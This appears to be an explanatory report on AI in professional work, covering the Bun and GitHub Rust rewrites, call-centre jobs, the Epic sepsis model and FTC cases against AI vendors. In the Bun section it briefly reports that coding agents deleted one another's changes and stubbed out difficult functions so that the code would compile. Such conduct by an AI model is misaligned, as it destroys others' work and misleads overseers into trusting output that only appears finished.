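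Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, and lawyers who file invented cases have usually skipped this check. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker that is free for a few documents a month. A reviewer will find it much harder to spot when the AI has misinterpreted a real case.

### Bun's translation into Rust

Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory. In Zig, programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory, while Rust does much of this automatically and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

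Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude put the results in a guide for the other agents.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.
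3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Another agent then made the corrections.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

At peak, about 64 agents worked at once, and they needed a supervisor who understood the work. Early on they deleted one another's changes, and later they made the program compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed both problems and changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He had written the first version of Bun and previously translated a similar program between languages.

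The tests mattered at least as much. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. They were written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new program. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test to make the program pass, and says he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

Even so, 19 known errors got through. One came from a line of code that looked almost the same in both languages. The line performed an action and checked the result, but Rust removes such checks from the finished version of a program, and here it removed the action too, so some web pages stopped updating properly in the finished version, although the test version worked. The team has fixed all 19 errors, and the new program corrects 128 errors in the old one. In one test of repeated work, the new program used 609 megabytes of memory,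 compared with 6,745 for the old one.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work, which makes the cost $55,000 per engineer-year. That excludes his own time and the years of work that went into the tests. But he adds that the team would never have spent that year on a rewrite. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old code, so the agents didn't take anyone's job.

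Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from the story, but there is some outside evidence. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found in it the new version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. Anthropic had been shipping that version to users since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from AI or Rust, and how much from redoing hurried work. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that Sumner's early approach led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley created Zig and has an interest in defending it, but Sumner also says that other users of Zig did not have Bun's problems.

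### GitHub's agent software

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, did something similar more slowly. It used its Copilot agent to rewrite the scaffold that runs the agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

GitHub used AI to help rewrite its Copilot runtime in Rust one component at a time, whereas Bun's agents translated everything at once. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) describes 128 sets of changes over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that GitHub released the product 135 times during the work, and that the team reports large improvements in memory use and start-up time.

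Toub put the cost at about $120,000 in AI usage plus three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer, a very senior rank at Microsoft, and had a team supporting him. He can't have read all the code closely, because 800,000 lines in three 40-hour weeks would mean over 6,600 lines an hour. GitHub must have relied heavily on tests and other people's reviews.

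Engineer's Codex explains that rewrites suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the team can compare the two. A new product has no such reference, so people have to decide how it should work, often by trial and error. But old programs also behave in ways that nobody has written down, and agents tend to miss those behaviours.

Executives could easily draw too broad a conclusion from these projects. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It calls the suggestion that a few engineers could modernise a system of several million lines in months dangerously naive. Bun and Copilot are smaller than such a system, and their own developers supervised the work. A bank whose old payment system has few tests and whose original programmers have retired would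 start from a much worse position.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | How to check the work | When someone checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | Run the existing tests | Before the new code replaced the old |
| GitHub | Run tests and review the code | As each component changed |
| Deloitte | Look up the references | After delivery, when an academic noticed errors |
| Court filings | Look up the cited cases | After filing |
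| Commonwealth Bank | Measure the remaining calls | After announcing the cuts |
| Klarna | Measure the quality of service | While customers were already using the assistant |

Errors in AI's work can go unnoticed, even when they are easy to check for, if checking is not part of the process. Lawyers keep filing invented citations, though a citation is easier to check than a line of Rust. At Bun, the new code had to pass checks before it could replace the old. A law firm could similarly refuse to file a document until someone has opened every case it cites.

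The harm from discovering a mistake late also differed. Engineers can correct a faulty program and release it again, as Bun's team did 19 times. A judge will remember that a lawyer cited an invented case. The Commonwealth Bank could restore the jobs, but the people who held them had already worried for weeks.

Better models also explain part of the difference. The Deloitte and Klarna cases began with systems from 2025 or earlier, while Sumner had a model that was not yet on general sale. A 2026 model might not have invented Deloitte's references. But courts were still dealing with invented citations throughout 2026, when much better models were available, so better models alone have not solved the problem.

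When our accounting practice moves a client's records to new accounting software, the job is much like Bun's. The balances in the new system should match those in the old one, and an accountant who knows the client can investigate any differences before switching over. Advice on salary and tax, like Deloitte's report, has no earlier version to compare it with.

The two software projects are strong evidence that an expert with agents can now do work that used to take a team, but weaker evidence that the expert can be replaced. Relying on one model is also risky. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time after the rewrite because of US export controls. Bun's engineers could carry on without it, which would not be possible at a firm that had dismissed its engineers.

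### Call centres and layoffs credited to AI

AI does seem to be replacing people in some work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since the records began in 2009.

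In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while the others kept growing, so a general slowdown in office work doesn't explain the fall well. Half of the workers who leave call centres there find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

Offshoring is another possible cause of job losses in rich countries, and AI may encourage it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software makes translation seamless. But moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total, so the global fall is better evidence of substitution than a fall in one country would be. Better websites could also have contributed by letting customers solve more problems themselves.

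The 5.3% fall is small compared with the vendors' claims. If most companies could give AI two thirds of their customer service work, as Klarna did with its chats, and demand stayed the same, employment would eventually fall by far more. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. Its figures include information technology and other office services, so the growth is consistent with a fall in call centre jobs elsewhere.

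Employers' explanations for job cuts need care, because an executive who blames AI sounds more forward-looking than one who blames weak sales or earlier over-hiring. At the call-centre company TP, it is hard to say how much of any reduction AI caused, because a single savings programme combines AI with other cost-cutting, according to Revelio Labs.

Counting layoffs can also miss AI's effects. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. AI may be slowing recruitment without raising unemployment, much as Klarna shrank by not replacing people who left. The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and AI is only one possible reason why it didn't.

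### Which cases become public

Successes and failures both attract more attention than ordinary results. A company that sells AI will publicise a rewrite that took 11 days, but has little reason to publicise one it abandoned after three months. Judges put invented citations on the public record, but nobody reports a filing in which AI found a useful precedent and a lawyer confirmed it. A project that saved each employee twenty minutes a week rarely appears in the news.

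An employer can therefore learn from these cases how AI projects succeed or fail, but not how often they do either. Records from hundreds of firms, like those in the Jellyfish study of software teams, are a better guide to the usual result because they include firms where nothing remarkable happened.

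## What goes wrong when different technologies are all called AI?

The agents that rewrote Bun and the assistant that answers Klarna's customers run on general-purpose models, but many other products sold as AI work differently. An accounting practice could easily own four products called AI: a chatbot that drafts letters, a program that scores how likely each client is to pay late, a scanner that reads receipts, and a tool that matches bank payments to invoices using rules written by a programmer. Improving the chatbot would not improve the other three, so a partner who thinks of all four as "AI" may expect too much of some and too little of others.

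### Five kinds of system

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | A request, often with files | Text, images, code or commands to other software | Run the code, mark the work against a checklist or compare it with a professional's |
| Predictive scoring tool | Records about a person, case or machine | A score or probability | Wait, then compare the scores with what happened |
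| Perception or robotics system | Pictures, sound or sensor readings | A label, a transcript or a movement | Compare the labels with correct ones, or count completed tasks |
| Specialised scientific model | Scientific data, such as a protein's sequence | A structure, design or forecast | Compare the result with measurements |
| Rule-based software | Data in a fixed format | Whatever the rules specify | Check the rules and try unusual cases |

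The last column matters most to a buyer. An accountant can judge a draft letter by reading it, but nobody can tell by looking at a 70% risk of late payment whether it should have been 30%. The practice would have to collect many such scores and check whether about 70 in every 100 clients with that score paid late. The rule-based matching tool gives the same answer every time, which is an advantage over a chatbot. But if a client pays two invoices with one transfer, the tool will fail unless somebody wrote a rule for that.

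Buyers can't always tell from a product's behaviour which technology it uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that ran on simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce a question about what made the user think so.

### A world with only the word "vehicle"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor open their book *AI Snake Oil* by imagining a world where the only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When engineers build a better rocket, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ring their car dealer to ask when the new models will arrive. Fraud is common because consumers don't know what to believe. Spike (2024) reprints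 the passage in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "AI" covers technologies that have to be discussed separately. ChatGPT and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. Their book therefore separates generative AI from predictive AI, which estimates what will happen in order to inform a decision now. In 2024 they considered the progress of generative AI genuine but found the products immature and unreliable. They define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and they find most of it among predictive tools that organisations use to make decisions about people.

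They also predict that predictive AI will probably never work, because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. That conclusion is broader than their argument, which doesn't apply to one of their own examples of predictive AI, a tool that estimates whether a piece of machinery will fail in the next month. The argument is much stronger against a score for how well a job applicant will perform, because much of what will determine their performance hasn't happened yet, such as a quarrel with a manager or a move to another city. Like "vehicle", the term "predictive AI" somewhat obscures the differences between the things it covers.

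Whether a product works also depends on what "work" means. A lender with 100,000 customers can make money from a score that is only slightly better than guessing because the errors average out, but this doesn't help an applicant the lender turns down because of that score.

### Is "AI" only a marketing term?

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to say which AI they mean. The linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna would rather do without the term. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term that "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies". In their view, sellers use it when they will profit from making a product seem human. Calculators, for example, are not sold as AI, even though they are far better than people at arithmetic.

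Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of automation and to ask what exactly a product automates. They distinguish between making decisions, classifying, recommending, converting information from one format to another (as in transcription and translation), and generating text or images. This helps buyers such as an accounting practice, which might find that an "AI accountant" is software that matches payments to invoices, and could then see how much of an accountant's work it doesn't do.

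The history partly supports their claim. Companies sold speech synthesis, machine translation and image processing for years without calling them AI, because the term was out of fashion, and adopted it in the 2010s. But deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, became practical at about the same time and proved useful for many of these tasks. The term therefore referred to something the products had in common, even if it also helped to sell them. Bender also acknowledges that AI is the name of a research field, which has had its own conferences since 1969.

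Bender and Hanna argue that if people think of a photo-sharpening tool and a fluent chatbot as the same "intelligence", each will seem cleverer than it would alone. People will then accept automation more readily elsewhere, for example in deciding who receives welfare benefits. This is plausible, but Bender and Hanna do not measure how people react. A direct test would give two groups of buyers product descriptions that differ only in whether they include the word "AI", and compare how much each group trusted the product and would pay for it. The label could also put some buyers off.

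### Protein models and office software

AlphaFold's success at predicting the shapes of proteins is almost no evidence about bookkeeping software, because AlphaFold can't read an invoice. A vendor might still tell an accounting practice that AI can surely close the books, since it can now forecast the weather and work out protein shapes. Systems such as AlphaFold calculate a protein's likely shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers could train them on a large archive of measured shapes and check the results against further measurements. There is no comparable archive of right answers to whether a client should take a salary or leave the money in the company.

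The pitch can still persuade a buyer who imagines one technology behind all these achievements, an impression that Bender considers part of the marketing.

Developers of scientific models are often more careful about their own results. In describing its specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, OpenAI warns that scores from computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value". Better scores may not make a model more useful in practice, so laboratory tests matter. If these scores are weak evidence of how proteins will perform in a laboratory, they are much weaker evidence of how well AI would handle a client's ledger.

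An inference from one product to another is more reliable when both run on the same model, but it can still fail. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had very different results in mathematics and office administration.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool used a form of logistic regression, a statistical method much older than chatbots. It multiplied facts about the patient by fixed weights and converted the total into a probability.

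Researchers usually measure tools that predict sepsis by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Outside researchers found much lower figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found 0.65. At that level, the tool ranks about one in three pairs of patients in the wrong order. Results ranged across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

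One likely reason is that the tool used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion.

Chatbots have improved enormously since these figures came out, but that progress did not improve Epic's formula, because its weights were fixed. A hospital manager who dismissed the figures as old because "AI" has improved would be confusing the two technologies. Epic had to replace the formula. The second version, from 2022, uses a different statistical method (a large set of decision trees), and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

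Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| Measure, range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row is based on an alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, so the poor results for version 1 now apply only to hospitals that have not switched. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still used version 1.

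Even the better version produces many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. In 1,000 visits, the tool would flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and about 163 of the 959 without it, so only 13% of its alerts would be correct. The analysis also left out 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases, in which patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. If those cases count as missed, the tool would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases instead of 60%.

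A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that a larger share of alerts will be correct. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, but only 20% of its flagged visits involved sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, but 26% of its flagged visits involved sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

These figures have little to do with how well a model writes. A buyer of a scoring tool should ask for an outside validation of the exact version on sale, preferably at a similar organisation.

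### Builder.ai's engineers

People can also do work that a customer believes AI has done. Builder.ai, a British start-up backed by Microsoft, sold websites and mobile apps made with the help of an AI called Natasha. When the company collapsed in 2025, news outlets reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India.

The story that Builder.ai used 700 engineers to fake its AI appears to be false. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* traces it to a social media post by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record as a reporter. The newsletter had repeated the claim a week earlier and corrected it after talking to former engineers at the company. They described a working code generator that about 15 engineers had built on top of GPT and Claude. It planned the software, wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it only if the tests passed.

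But Builder.ai did depend on a lot of human work. It also sold bespoke development, for which it used between 500 and 1,000 programmers from outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere. It was working on more than 500 customers' apps in 2024, which suggests one or two outsourced programmers per app. The company built software to check the programmers' faces and catch those who billed for eight hours but worked fewer. Former employees said people at the company disagreed about whether its main product was the AI or the programmers.

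The Pragmatic Engineer argues that faking an AI with people would have made no sense in 2024, because customers would have noticed the delay and the programmers would have used a language model to keep up. This is convincing for 2024, but Builder.ai was already presenting Natasha in 2021, before such models were widely available. Its pitch at the time did mention the people, saying in Natasha's voice that "my network of geeks" would build the app. It remains unclear how much of a typical app the AI wrote. The former engineers have a reason to defend their work, since the viral story could damage their careers.

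Builder.ai faces allegations about its finances, which don't show that its code generator was fake and wouldn't be refuted by proof that it worked. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reports that a lender took $37 million from the company's accounts and left it with $5 million. The Financial Times, as quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) describes a US criminal investigation into possible fraud. In *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India*, Coyle and Rubenfeld (2026) report an allegation in India that the founder received millions of dollars in laundered funds.

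In a clearer case, US prosecutors allege that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, sold human work as AI. Even if nobody lied, it matters to customers whether people do part of the work, because the price will then rise with the number of jobs and quality will depend on who is on shift. An accounting practice would also need to know which people outside the firm can read its clients' records.

### The strongest model and the one the customer uses

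The names of general-purpose models cause similar confusion. "GPT-6" covers several models, including Astra and Sol, and each can run at several levels of effort. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra without reasoning separately from GPT-6 Astra at low effort. This is sensible because one model at two settings can perform as differently as two models.

In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it measures capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. It runs its safety evaluations at the lowest available settings, because those reflect "the vast majority of usage". Both choices are reasonable, and anyone worried about misuse needs to know the model's upper limit. But an employer whose staff use the quickest setting can't assume that they will get the performance measured at maximum effort.

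The model with the best score is sometimes unavailable to customers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes the announcement's claim that "an internal research model" matched or beat specialised models on many tasks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese report, gives results for MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a given feature. The internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, so the claim that OpenAI's AI beats specialised protein models was true on this test only for the internal model.

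A buyer can avoid most of these problems by asking for the exact model, effort setting, scaffold and date behind any score. If the vendor's product uses a cheaper system, the buyer should ask for that system's score.

### One chatbot's mistake

Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they treat one system's failure as proof that no AI can do the work. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* describes a 2024 Google search for oceans in the solar system that are not made of water. Google's AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its saltwater ocean. The article draws no wider conclusion from the error. Doing so would mean judging every model on sale in December 2026 by a free search feature from two years earlier.

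A single mistake proves that a system isn't perfectly reliable, but not how often it fails, and it is even weaker evidence about a different system.

Experts can misjudge what technology in their own field can do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist recalls choosing tasks, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter, that he thought robots with only cameras and simple grippers could not do because they lacked a sense of touch. Robots learned the tasks from more video demonstrations, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

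*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes a more general claim by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." In November 2026, two language models led a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground, the evaluation firm that compiles the ranking, also reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Brooks's claim was too strong, though he may still be right about some of the hard problems.

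### What remains when one model does everything

The robot ranking also gives a reason to question the vehicle comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 about technologies with little in common, and Bender wrote in January 2026 that the systems called AI were all separate and purpose-built. But general-purpose models now do several of these jobs. If the same model drafts letters, designs proteins and steers a robot, perhaps "AI" is becoming a reasonable name for one thing.

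The protein work is good evidence for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models worked with reasoning and code. In one example, the task was to design a small protein that would attach to a receptor in the immune system. According to 凤凰网, the model proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes. The laboratory tested 322 designs across five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target.

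For that result, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original RFdiffusion paper had reported a 19% success rate, though in a separate experiment. The general model did better at redesigning parts of existing proteins. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to their targets.

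Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes. That is remarkable for a model that people also use to write emails, but a 39% failure rate would be too high for a warehouse worker.

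How well a general model controls a robot depends partly on the software between them. In earlier research, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained for the purpose. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in an October comparison, four general models beat the specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the testers told it to hold the handles.

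The boundaries between the technologies are weakening, and a buyer can no longer assume that a chatbot and a robot controller are unrelated. But each use still needs its own test. A protein design has to bind in a laboratory, and a robot has to put the box on the shelf. Even for the same model, success at one is poor evidence about the other.

Predictive scoring shows this most clearly, because general models are moving into that work too. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes decisions about 1,500 documents, such as résumés, receipts and invoices. It also checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the testers reorder or reword the options. A model that does well on these tests may be very useful for sorting invoices. But while a marker can check a decision about an invoice the same day, nobody can check a prediction about an applicant's performance until the applicant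 has done the job. If the accounting practice asked a general model which clients would pay late, it would probably get a fluent explanation with each score, but it would still have to wait to see who paid.

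## What does the law require of claims that AI can replace professionals?

Vendors have wide freedom to call their software AI, but in the United States they need evidence for any factual claim about what it can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It has acted against companies that advertised AI as a substitute for lawyers or sales staff, though none of these companies was a large AI laboratory.

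### Evidence before the advertisement

Under a policy that it still applies, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. They need this evidence, which the FTC calls substantiation, because stating a fact in an advertisement implies having grounds for it. A vendor without such grounds breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, though the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case.

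A vendor that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence the vendor needs by weighing factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A vendor therefore needs better evidence to advertise tax advice than to advertise meeting summaries.

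The requirement doesn't apply to puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But context can turn puffery into a factual claim. The FTC's policy on deception (1983) gives the example of a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC rejected this defence because the phrase, alongside the company's other inflated claims, made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others.

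The FTC judges an advertisement by the impression the whole ad would make on a reasonable member of its audience. A benchmark score might therefore mislead the owner of a small accounting practice but not the head of engineering at a software company. Accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline.

These rules apply differently to three typical claims:

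- **"The most intelligent model."** On its own, this is close to puffery, because people don't agree on how to measure intelligence. Above a table of test scores, buyers could reasonably take it to mean that the model came first. OpenAI could hardly have supported that meaning with its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where three Anthropic models had higher scores on the composite index.
- **"Performs like a human lawyer."** This is a factual claim, because a vendor can compare the software's work with that of lawyers. The comparison has to cover the work that the advertisement leads customers to expect, which may include asking questions and spotting a missed deadline.
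- **"Scores 75% on test X."** A vendor can support the literal claim by running the test properly. The difficulty is what the claim implies. If reasonable buyers could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. A true score could therefore be deceptive if buyers reasonably concluded that the product would do 75% of their own work.

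### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. Its chief executive said he wanted to replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the robot "astonishingly similar" to human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

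According to the FTC, when a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and then invited further questions or concerns. Whatever the customer typed, it gave the same irrelevant reply about updating their personal details. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be expensive. A lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, since a claim can expire, and whether anyone saw it.

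DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. The service used OpenAI's ChatGPT and other software, but the FTC alleges that none of it had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of US law. The FTC also alleges that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

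The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021 for practising law without a licence. Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the phrase was still in the app stores in November 2023.

The FTC announced its case in September 2024 and finalized the settlement in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 and to pay $193,000, roughly what 890 subscribers would have paid in a year at $36 every two months.

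The FTC's *Decision and Order* also restricts DoNotPay's future advertising, and these restrictions may matter more. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that an online product performs a professional service as a professional would unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. The order covers work outside law too, including accounting, bookkeeping, engineering, translation and medical services. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. DoNotPay must also keep any test results and complaints that cast doubt on its claims, so it can't show the FTC only favourable evidence.

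The absence of tests was enough for the FTC to bring a case, so it did not try to prove that DoNotPay's demand letters were worse than a lawyer's. It also did not ban the robot-lawyer claim permanently. DoNotPay could advertise that a current model drafts demand letters as well as lawyers do if a fair comparison showed this.

A high score on GDPval might provide some of this evidence. But it would support the claim "drafts documents as well as a professional" better than "performs like a lawyer", because the test doesn't involve talking to clients.

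### Air AI and the whole job of a sales agent

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, an Arizona company that sold business coaching and software for making sales calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its AI "can do the entire job of a full time agent". A marketing video compared the AI with an average sales representative, who it said takes holidays, burns out and costs $115,000 to replace. It claimed that an employer using the AI could hire 100,000 representatives "at the tap of a button".

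The FTC alleges that the software often could not place outbound calls to businesses, make appointments or take down an email address. Customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months preparing the software to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. It read aloud parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers. The customer decided he couldn't show the software to the building company.

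Many customers had also bought licences to resell the technology. Air AI charged between $25,000 and $100,000 for these and told buyers they could earn a fortune from them. The FTC puts customers' total losses at about $19 million. Much of the case concerned these promises of income, along with refund guarantees that the company rarely honoured, so it is a weaker precedent for claims about replacing staff than the advertising might suggest.

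Air AI and its owners settled with the FTC in March 2026, according to MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026). The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount. The payment is about a quarter of one percent of what the FTC believes customers lost. The order also bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product they sell. The FTC says the order takes effect only if a judge approves it.

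### Workado's 98.3%

The Workado case is closer to a dispute about a benchmark. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised its accuracy as 98.3%. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on abstracts of research papers and published their test results. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic writing and used it to advertise a tool for blog posts and marketing copy.

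The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the settlement, it described the 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. That is too harsh, because the tool correctly identified about 96% of the human texts if half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test. Its main fault was missing AI-written text, which is serious because people buy the product to find such text.

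The FTC's order against Workado, made final in August 2025, forbids the company to advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order required no payment, but each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

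The same reasoning could apply to general-purpose AI. A vendor that advertised bookkeeping software with a 95% score on consulting tasks would also be using a result from one kind of work to sell a product for another. The timeliness requirement could also matter, because vendors often replace the model behind a product. It is less clear how much testing would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for such evidence are still developing and will probably require information about how the company tested and trained the model.

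### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas mainly concern safety incidents and safeguards. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who says they also ask for marketing materials.

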